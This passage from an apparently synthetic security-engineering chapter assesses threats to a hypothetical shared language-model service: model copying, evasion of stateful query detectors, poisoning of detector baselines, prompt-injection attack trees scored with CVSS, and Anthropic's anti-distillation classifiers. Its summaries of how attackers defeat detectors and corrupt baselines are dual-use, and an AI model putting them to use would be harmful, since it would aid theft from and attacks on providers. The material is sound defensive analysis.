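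Liu, Guo and Dong let attackers adapt in one setting, a model that judges the sentiment of film reviews. Choosing prompts closer to normal traffic reduced detection from 84% to 70% when 5% of traffic was hostile, but it also reduced the copy's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%. When 10% or more of traffic was hostile, the detector still caught every attack. The researchers acknowledge that a stronger attacker might hide better without losing as much quality.

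Older detectors can fail even when attackers don't adapt to evade them. PRADA was designed for image models, and when Liu, Guo and Dong applied its original method to text, it flagged 51.6% of innocent users and 49.0% of attackers.

A provider that fails to detect its model being copied could try to identify the copy afterward. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested a method called DuFFin, which checks how often a suspect model gives the same answers as the original. They compared each of three copies with each of four models that weren't copies. In only two of the 12 pairs did the copy agree with the original more often than the other model did. The highest agreement came from another model in the original's own family, so a provider shouldn't accuse a competitor on this evidence alone.

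### How well detectors of evasion work

An attacker searching for an image that the model misclassifies usually sends many slightly different versions of one image. The detector Blacklight stores fingerprints of parts of every image, regardless of who sent it, and rejects images that match earlier ones too closely. It stopped all six standard attacks in Feng and colleagues' tests.

They then designed attacks that use each refusal as information. The attacker first finds how different two images must be to get past the detector, then searches with images that differ by slightly more than that. For every combination of detector and data set they tested, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time or more. The extra queries would have cost $1 to $18 on commercial services. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), a newer attack with randomized queries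 escaped Blacklight every time.

A provider can withhold this feedback by alerting its staff instead of refusing the request immediately. The attacker keeps receiving answers until someone acts, so this approach suits slow attacks better than urgent ones.

Similarity also causes false alarms, because consecutive pictures from a security camera are nearly identical. The detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore looks for similar images first, then tests whether the model's confidence scores are correlated over time. An attacker chooses each image in response to earlier results, so the scores tend to follow a trend, whereas scores for camera pictures vary without one.

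Blacklight's average false-alarm rates were 31% and 42% on two image data sets, mostly because of camera pictures. The new detector's were 0% and 6%, and it caught nearly all the hostile queries. Retuning Blacklight removed its false alarms, but it then caught only 67% and 54% of the attacks. Lee and colleagues report that their method withstands Feng and colleagues' attack. But that attack was designed to defeat similarity checks, and an attacker who knew that the method also checks for the trend might try to disguise that too.

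These results are for image classifiers. The law firm's opponent may need only five reworded drafts of a clause, too few for either signal to help much.

### How many alerts are right

A detector can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms if attackers are rare. Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts, of which 100 are hostile. A detector catches 95% of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags

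- 100 × 0.95 = 95 hostile accounts
- 99,900 × 0.01 = 999 innocent accounts

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags (8.7%) are correct. If each flag takes 15 minutes to investigate, one person needs almost seven working weeks to check them all. A service that banned every flagged account would lose about ten honest customers for each attacker.

A second signal helps if its errors are independent of the first signal's errors. Suppose the first compares prompts and the second checks whether accounts share payment details. The next table shows what happens if the provider investigates only accounts that both signals flag.

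| Second signal | Hostile accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Equally good and independent | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Weaker but independent: catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 76 | 50 | 60% |
| Catches 95%, but also flags half of the innocent accounts that the first signal flagged | 90 | 500 | 15% |

The general rule uses odds, the number of hostile accounts for each innocent one:

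odds after a flag = odds before × (share of hostile accounts flagged / share of innocent accounts flagged)

The odds start at 1 to 999. Each flag from a good signal multiplies them by 95, giving about 1 to 10.5 after one and 9 to 1 after two.

The last row of the table is the most worrying because one innocent cause could trigger both signals. For example, students in a university class might all use the same exercise and the same payment card. The provider can test for this by running both signals on accounts it knows to be honest and counting how often they both flag the same account.

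Requiring two flags also misses more attackers, ten instead of five in the second row and 24 in the third. The provider could investigate accounts with both flags first and keep watching those with one, without closing any account because of a single flag.

Lee and colleagues define the "false-positive rate" in one place as the share of innocent queries that the detector flags, and in another as the share of flagged queries that are innocent. With 99,900 innocent accounts and 95 correct flags, a 6% rate would mean 5,994 false flags under the first definition and about six under the second, so it helps to ask for the raw counts when comparing detectors.

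### Protecting the monitoring

Monitoring tools contain information that helps attackers, and disabling them can hide an attack. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter reads each GPU's temperature, load, memory use and errors, and publishes them over the network. According to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers that exposed these readings to the internet without a login. Between March and May 2026, the servers reported data on over 12,000 GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organizations.

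An outsider who can see a server's load can tell when the server is quiet enough to measure its cache timing or busy enough to saturate easily. The readings also identify the hardware, which would help an attacker build a matching test server.

About a quarter of the exposed servers also offered debugging pages that anyone could open. Enough simultaneous requests to these pages could use up the exporter's memory and crash it, leaving operators unable to monitor their GPUs' health and activity. The load could also slow models running on the same machine. NVIDIA published the flaw, CVE-2026-47483, on July 28 with a severity score of 8.2. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) lists a high impact on availability and a low one on confidentiality. CERT.UG's *NVIDIA DCGM Exporter* rates the severity "Medium" but warns that an attack would severely disrupt monitoring and alerting.

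Operators should install NVIDIA's fix, turn off the debugging pages and restrict the exporter to the monitoring network. They also need to know who runs each exporter. The cloud provider Voltage Park said its customers had deployed all the exposed DCGM Exporters on its infrastructure. AMD has also fixed a flaw in its own GPU exporter, rated 9.2, that could let a remote attacker change a GPU's configuration.

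The provider should treat missing readings as an alert. If the GPU readings stop while the engine's waiting times rise, someone should investigate both together. The monitoring server should also collect records as events happen and store them where replicas can't alter them. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over a replica could delete the evidence.

Attackers can also corrupt the data that defines normal traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong added hostile prompts to their detector's reference data. When these prompts made up 5% of the data, the detector wrongly flagged 62.7% of innocent windows and caught only 0.3% of windows in which 5% of prompts were hostile. With 1% contamination, it caught 31.0% of those hostile windows, down from 59.7% with clean data. If the provider recalibrated every week on the previous week's traffic, a slow copying campaign could become part of the baseline. The provider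 should keep a reference set from customers it has checked and compare each new baseline with that set before using it.

### What to store and for how long

Some of these signals depend on the text of prompts, and storing prompts creates a new target for attackers. If the provider kept the hospital's prompts for 30 days, it would hold about 360,000 of them, many containing patient notes. A cached block disappears after about 20 minutes on a busy day, so the log would keep the same text in readable form for more than 2,000 times as long.

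The provider can detect most threats with less. The retention periods below are invented.

| Record | What it helps detect | What a thief of the record could learn | Keep for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account, time, token counts, replica and cached tokens | Saturation, cache probing, some stolen keys | When and how much each customer uses the service | 90 days |
| Payment and network details | Coordinated accounts | Who the customers are | 90 days after the account closes |
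| Keyed fingerprints of prompt beginnings | Repeated and slightly changed prompts | Which prompts match; with the key, whether a guessed text is among them | 7 days |
| Embeddings of developers' prompts | Copying | The subject, and possibly much of the wording | 30 days |
| Full text from a suspicious account | Whether an alert is right | Everything in the prompts | 14 days, starting only after an alert |

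Fingerprints and embeddings are less revealing than text, but they aren't anonymous. If the provider used a hash with no secret key, anyone who stole the fingerprints could test whether a particular letter was among them. That would recreate the cache leak in a form that lasts for days. The provider should therefore keep the key where people who can read the records can't access it.

Short retention makes slow attacks harder to find, because a seven-day record can't show that an account has been querying the same subject for three months. A short history may be enough to detect evasion, since each attack needs many similar queries. Blacklight clears its fingerprints daily, and Feng and colleagues report its designers' estimate that even the fastest attack would take about three years if the attacker waited for each reset. Copying a model can continue for months, so the provider could keep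 daily totals for each account and subject after deleting the embeddings.

The provider doesn't need to keep the hospital's prompts in its text-based records. The hospital's adapter is worth protecting, but the provider can look for signs of a stolen key without reading the prompts, by watching for unfamiliar networks, unusual hours and changes in request length. A careful thief could avoid leaving these signs, and the hospital should know that when it agrees to the arrangement. If an alert requires someone to read the prompts, the provider can send the hospital the request times and identifiers so that the hospital's own staff can find and read them.

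## Choosing controls and repeating the assessment

The provider knows from the ranking which threats matter most, but not which controls to install first. A control is most useful when it blocks a step that several attacks depend on, because it then hinders them all. An assessor can find such steps by drawing every route to an attacker's goal as a tree.

### Attack-defence trees

An *attack-defence tree* has the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it underneath. Each control is attached to the step it makes harder. Steps combine in three ways:

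- OR: any one step is enough. To read the hospital's prompts, an attacker could take over a replica or the container orchestrator.
- AND: the attacker needs every step, in any order. To time the old shared cache, a developer had to know the hospital's instructions and reach the same replica.
- Ordered AND: the attacker needs every step, in a fixed order. A malicious adapter has to get onto a replica before it can read that replica's memory.

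A defender can stop an attack by blocking one step if the attacker needs all of them (an AND), but has to block every branch if any one would be enough (an OR). For example, the provider could stop the timing attack by salting the cache, even if the hospital's instructions were public.

In Nagaraja and Bahsi's healthcare trees, an attacker can prepare for prompt injection in any of five ways: stealing a clinician's login, infecting a clinician's computer, misusing a legitimate account, stealing an API key or intercepting web traffic. Each gives the attacker control of the channel that carries prompts. In the execution step that follows, the attacker delivers the hostile instruction.

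### Scoring a path

Nagaraja and Bahsi score each step with the exploitability formula from version 3.1 of CVSS:

*E* = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

| Factor | Question | Values used here |
|---|---|---|
| *AV* | Where must the attacker be? | 0.85 if anywhere on the network |
| *AC* | Does the attack need special conditions? | 0.77 if no, 0.44 if yes |
| *PR* | What rights must the attacker already have? | 0.85 for none, 0.62 for an ordinary account, 0.27 for an administrator's |
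| *UI* | Must somebody else do something, such as click a link? | 0.85 if no, 0.62 if yes |

An attack over the network that needs no special conditions, rights or help scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, the highest possible. To choose the values for each step, the researchers looked for similar published vulnerabilities in existing software. If several fitted, they used the one easiest to exploit.

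They then combine the steps. An OR takes the highest score among its branches, because the attacker will choose the easiest. An AND takes the lowest, because the hardest step decides whether the attack succeeds. For a whole path,

*E*path = min(*E*preconditions, *E*execution)

Harm enters only once, at the goal:

severity = impact + *E*path, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

If the goal seriously damages only one of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. For prompt injection, both the easiest precondition and the execution step score 3.89. The severity is therefore 3.60 + 3.89 = 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5.

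### Comparing four sets of controls

In this method, a control changes one or more of the factors. With strong multi-factor login, for example, an attacker needs an administrator's rights, rather than an ordinary account's, to impersonate a clinician, which lowers the score for that step from 2.84 to 1.23. Each control also has a cost level from 1 to 4, which reflects engineering work, new infrastructure, daily operation and inconvenience to users. Separating instructions from data in the prompt is level 1, and having a person approve important actions is level 4.

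Nagaraja and Bahsi compared four sets of controls against prompt injection:

| Controls | Preconditions | Execution | Path | Severity | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect clinicians' computers only | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Filter and structure prompts only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
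| Harden all preconditions and add human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Protecting the computers helps only a little because the attacker can switch to a stolen login. Human approval doesn't change the score once the preconditions are hard enough to meet, though a hospital may still want it for dangerous decisions.

For attacks on the workflow orchestrator, the best choice is instead to restrict which tasks it may run and in what order. This alone reduced severity from 7.5 to 5.3, and hardening the preconditions as well didn't lower it further.

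The cost column can mislead because it gives a range of levels, not a total. Hardening all five preconditions takes six controls, but its range of 2–3 looks no more expensive than the 3 for just one of them, the control that protects clinicians' computers. A provider with a fixed budget should estimate the working days for each control and add them up.

The score also leaves out controls that only detect an attack or shorten it, such as alerts and frequent key changes. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat these separately because they don't make an individual attempt harder. That is consistent, but a provider that chose controls by score alone would never buy monitoring.

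### Whether CVSS can tell these attacks apart

Bahar and Wazan, whose earlier study Nagaraja and Bahsi cite, found that CVSS scores barely vary between individual attacks on language models. The healthcare results seem to confirm this, since 13 of the 15 routes have a severity of 7.5, including those for hijacking a session, extracting training data and trapping an agent in an endless loop.

Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that the trees show differences that the final score doesn't show. Two routes may both score 7.5, but one depends on weak logins and the other on an orchestrator that doesn't check its tasks. They also argue that the change in a score after adding a control matters more than the score itself.

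The reply is convincing for the trees but much less so for the scores. An engineer can see from a tree where to put a control, even without scores. The analysts entered the changes in score by hand, using their own judgement. A filter that stops half of all injections and one that stops nearly all of them could both lower *AC* from 0.77 to 0.44, and adding a second filter would not lower it further. Measurements of how often a control stops attackers who adapt to it would be better evidence.

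Taking the highest score in an OR can also hide the benefit of a control. In the tree for leaked patient records, timing the cache is one alternative to hijacking a session, which scores 3.89. Closing the cache leak would therefore leave that route's severity unchanged at 7.5. In the provider's attack graph, by contrast, separating the caches reduced the chance of a leak from 0.424 to 0.10.

Another rule produces wrong results. The execution step takes the *AC* value that most of the preconditions have, counting even those the attacker never uses. Suppose there are two equally easy ways in and the defender makes one of them harder. The rule treats the resulting tie as difficult, so the path's score falls from 3.89 to 2.22 although the other way in is as easy as before. Nagaraja and Bahsi call this treatment of ties conservative, but it makes the system look safer. Adding three difficult ways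 to control the prompt channel would have the same effect, so an assessor could lower the score by finding more attacks.

The paper acknowledges that CVSS 3.1 has no way to express inflated costs, endless agent loops or leaks between tenants, and these include the main threats to a shared service. CVSS 4.0 may do better, but the paper's trees haven't been rescored with it yet.

The reductions are predictions from the formula, because the healthcare system is itself a model and nobody attacked a working assistant or installed the controls. For a shared deployment, it makes sense for the provider to use the trees to find common steps and its own tests to judge how much a control helps.

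### Anthropic's defences against copying

Real results from controls are rare, so Anthropic's account of its defences against distillation is useful. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

The company concentrated on protecting Claude's reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three kinds of control:

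- limits on moving reasoning data between accounts
- a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning
- bans, usage caps and charges for people who keep trying

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* had already described a two-stage design for a different purpose, blocking requests for dangerous information. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. An earlier version that used a single classifier on whole exchanges had raised computing costs by 50%. Because the first classifier doesn't refuse anything itself, it can be allowed more false alarms. If it flagged 5% of honest requests and the second wrongly blocked 2% of those, only 0.1% of honest requests would fail. These percentages are invented, and Anthropic may have built its distillation classifier differently.

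Anthropic measured the reduction by comparing the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted before and after the changes. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the result as "10 to 100 times lower", a cut of 90 to 99%. Because the comparison counted reasoning tokens, the figure appears to exclude ordinary answers, which are enough to copy a model for a narrow task. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, the drop followed the introduction of the classifier, and on some days the remaining extraction was too small to measure.

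The count includes only extraction that Anthropic recognizes, so if an attacker found a better disguise, the count would fall and the controls would seem to have worked. Attackers also divide their traffic among Anthropic's own API, other companies' clouds and rival models, so some of the copying may have moved elsewhere, as Zhipu's did when it gave up on Fable.

Even a large reduction can leave a lot of data. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. If the reduction applied equally to exchanges, 1.5 to 15 million would remain over a similar period. Training the s1 model took only 1,000, though a laboratory trying to match Claude on many tasks would need far more.

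Some developers had to update their software because Anthropic's defences now stop new accounts from editing Claude's earlier context. Anthropic gives a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its filter, and since September 24 it has charged for blocked requests in categories that meet this standard. An honest customer could therefore pay for a request that the filter wrongly blocked. If the rate is the share of honest requests that are blocked, a service with 60,000 honest requests a day would have fewer than 60 of them wrongly blocked. Anthropic says it has also given up significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

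All of these figures come from Anthropic, and the press reports cite no independent test of the reduction, the false-positive rate or the claim that the system is about as robust as the company's safeguards against bioweapons. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the defences. The drop is therefore good evidence that the controls disrupted existing campaigns, but weak evidence of how well they would work against attackers who have had time to adapt. Anthropic introduced several controls within a short period, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the drop.

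### Choosing the provider's next controls

The hypothetical provider can't simply adopt Anthropic's approach, because the provider's model returns no reasoning text and an attacker wants the same answers that honest customers pay for. The provider has to make copying harder at an earlier step.

Once the provider has separated its caches and given the hospital its own replicas, its highest scores are for copying, saturation and malicious adapters. All three routes can start with an account that anyone can open. The next table compares three possible controls, again with invented judgements about their effects.

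| Control | Copying | Saturation | Malicious adapter | What honest customers lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new control | 0.224 | 0.09 | 0.08 | Nothing |
| Verify developers before they can use the API | 0.14 | 0.054 | 0.06 | Developers can't start at once, and some won't share their details |
| Limit the tokens that all developers can have in progress | 0.224 | 0.03 | 0.08 | Developers wait at busy times |
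| Check and rewrite every adapter before loading it | 0.224 | 0.09 | 0.02 | Uploads take a few minutes longer |

Verification is the only option that lowers all three feasibility scores, from 0.8 to 0.5 for copying, from 0.5 to 0.3 for saturation and from 0.2 to 0.15 for a malicious adapter. These estimates could easily be optimistic, since CNN Chile describes networks with hundreds of thousands of accounts that used false identities and stolen payment methods. The provider should try to open twenty accounts under the new rules before entering the new scores.

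Building the adapter checker first would still be reasonable. The provider has suspended uploads until the checker is ready, so the delay is already hurting honest customers, and a successful attack could expose the law firm's contracts. The token limit comes next because it needs only a change at the gateway. Verification takes longer and requires the provider to decide how many developers it is willing to lose.

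Takeover of the container orchestrator isn't in the table because it has no score yet. The provider doesn't need a score to close a management port that outsiders shouldn't be able to reach.

### What NIST's overlays require

A provider might prefer to take its controls from an official standard. NIST maintains SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security and privacy controls. *Overlays* select and adapt those controls for particular kinds of system. NIST is developing overlays for AI but hasn't issued any yet.

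NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The outline is a discussion draft about predictive AI, so it doesn't cover the hypothetical provider's language model. NIST had planned to publish the first public draft early in the US fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The project was renamed on October 20, 2026, following an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

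The planned overlays cover five uses: language-model assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. None is specifically about serving several customers from one replica. NIST says organizations can adopt whichever suggestions apply to them, so a published overlay wouldn't by itself bind a private provider. A customer could still require it in a contract.

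Until then, the general catalogue, SP 800-53, is more useful. It already has controls on information left in shared system resources, denial of service and analysing the impact of changes. An auditor could ask the provider how it meets each of them. The catalogue doesn't describe cache salts or batch tests, so the provider has to supply those details.

### From an alert to a recorded risk

Suppose that three weeks after separating its caches, the provider gets an alert that a developer's request matched two of the hospital's cached blocks. Separate salts and replicas should make this impossible. The provider responds in six steps.

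1. **Contain the problem and save the evidence.** The logs show that both requests took a backup route, which sends traffic to the shared replicas when a tenant's usual ones are full. The gateway team blocks the hospital from that route and saves the request identifiers, routes, token counts and settings. The hospital may have to wait at busy times until the team fixes the fault.

2. **Find the cause.** The engine team runs the four-request cache test on both routes. The normal route passes and the backup route fails. Somebody wrote the backup route before the provider introduced salts, and it never attaches one. The developer turns out to have copied the opening lines of a public template that the hospital also uses. The match was an accident, but someone who knew all the instructions could have used the same fault to test for a patient's letter.

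3. **Choose a control that breaks the path.** Adding a salt to the backup route would fix this case. Rejecting every request without a salt before it reaches an engine would also cover routes that the provider adds later. The provider does both. In future, a forgotten salt will cause refused requests, which somebody will notice, where it would previously have caused a silent leak.

4. **Retest.** The team repeats the test that failed, then runs 300 trials on each route. It also sends a request without a salt, which the new check should refuse, and confirms that the hospital can still reuse its own instructions. A control that stopped the leak by switching off caching altogether would pass the security test but slow down every answer.

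5. **Change the score.** The second ranking gave cache leakage a feasibility of 0, which assumed that every request carried the right salt. While the fault existed, a feasibility of 0.1 would have been fairer, for a score of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.054. After the fix, the team enters 0.02 because another route could still attach the wrong salt. The new score of about 0.011 is still the lowest on the list, but the threat no longer vanishes from it.

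6. **Record the residual risk.** The register states what could still happen, what evidence supports the new score, who has accepted the risk and when that acceptance ends.

The provider should also tell the hospital about the faulty route, even though it found no sign of an attack. The hospital's requests used that route for three weeks, and the hospital has to decide whether its patients or regulators need to know.

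An incident should stay open after the third step, even if the fault appears to be fixed. GCVE later noted, for example, that the proposed patch for CVE-2026-7141 hadn't worked. Provider staff should lower a score only if a test shows that a control has made a difference, not just because they have spent money on it.

The records of residual risk might look like this:

| Threat | What could still happen | Evidence | Who accepts it |
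|---|---|---|---|
| Cache leakage | A new route attaches the wrong salt; clinicians can test for each other's prompts | 300 clean trials on each route | The hospital |
| Copying | A patient attacker with verified accounts copies one narrow skill | Attempts to open twenty accounts | The provider's management |
| Saturation | The law firm waits while developers use most of the shared replicas | A load test with separate results for each tenant | The law firm and the provider's management |

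The provider can accept losses to its own business, but it shouldn't accept a risk to patients on the hospital's behalf. If the hospital won't accept that risk, the provider has to add a control or stop offering that part of the service.

### What should trigger a new assessment

An assessment describes one version of the service, used by one set of customers. Five kinds of change are good reasons to repeat part of it:

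| Change | Example at the provider | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new engine version | An upgrade that fixes a security flaw | Tests of overlapping requests, cache separation and overload |
| A new cache setting | Replicas begin to share one cache server so that new copies start faster | The map, the cache test across replicas, and the check of who can reach the server |
| A new customer group | An insurance company joins | The list of attackers, the impact scores and the rules on who shares a salt |
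| A new tool connection | The law firm lets its assistant read incoming email | The firm's own register, especially its outgoing connections and token costs |
| A newly published attack | A paper describes a faster way to fill the cache | A comparison of the attack's preconditions with the provider's settings, then a test if they match |

Some of the insurance company's staff have copies of patients' letters and a financial interest in the patients' health, even if the company itself is honest. Forgetting a salt would therefore do more harm than before, so the provider should repeat the cache test before the company sends its first request.

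A provider needs to take more care with a published attack than with a change it makes itself. It can start by identifying which of the attack's preconditions hold in its deployment. If the attack works only when customers choose their own cache labels, and the provider's gateway discards those labels, the provider only needs to confirm with a test that the gateway does this. If every precondition holds, the provider should reproduce the attack on a separate replica. When attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the provider should update or disconnect the affected component before reproducing the attack.

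The provider can make these triggers hard to miss by linking each precondition in the register to the setting it depends on, so that anyone who changes the setting has to name the entries the change affects. This wouldn't catch gradual changes, such as a developer account growing into a second reseller, so the provider also reviews the whole register every three months.

A new assessment can also show that the provider no longer needs some controls. If the hospital left, its dedicated replica and backup would still cost $192 a day without protecting anyone. The provider could return them to the shared pool, but it should first delete the hospital's adapter and revoke the hospital's key.
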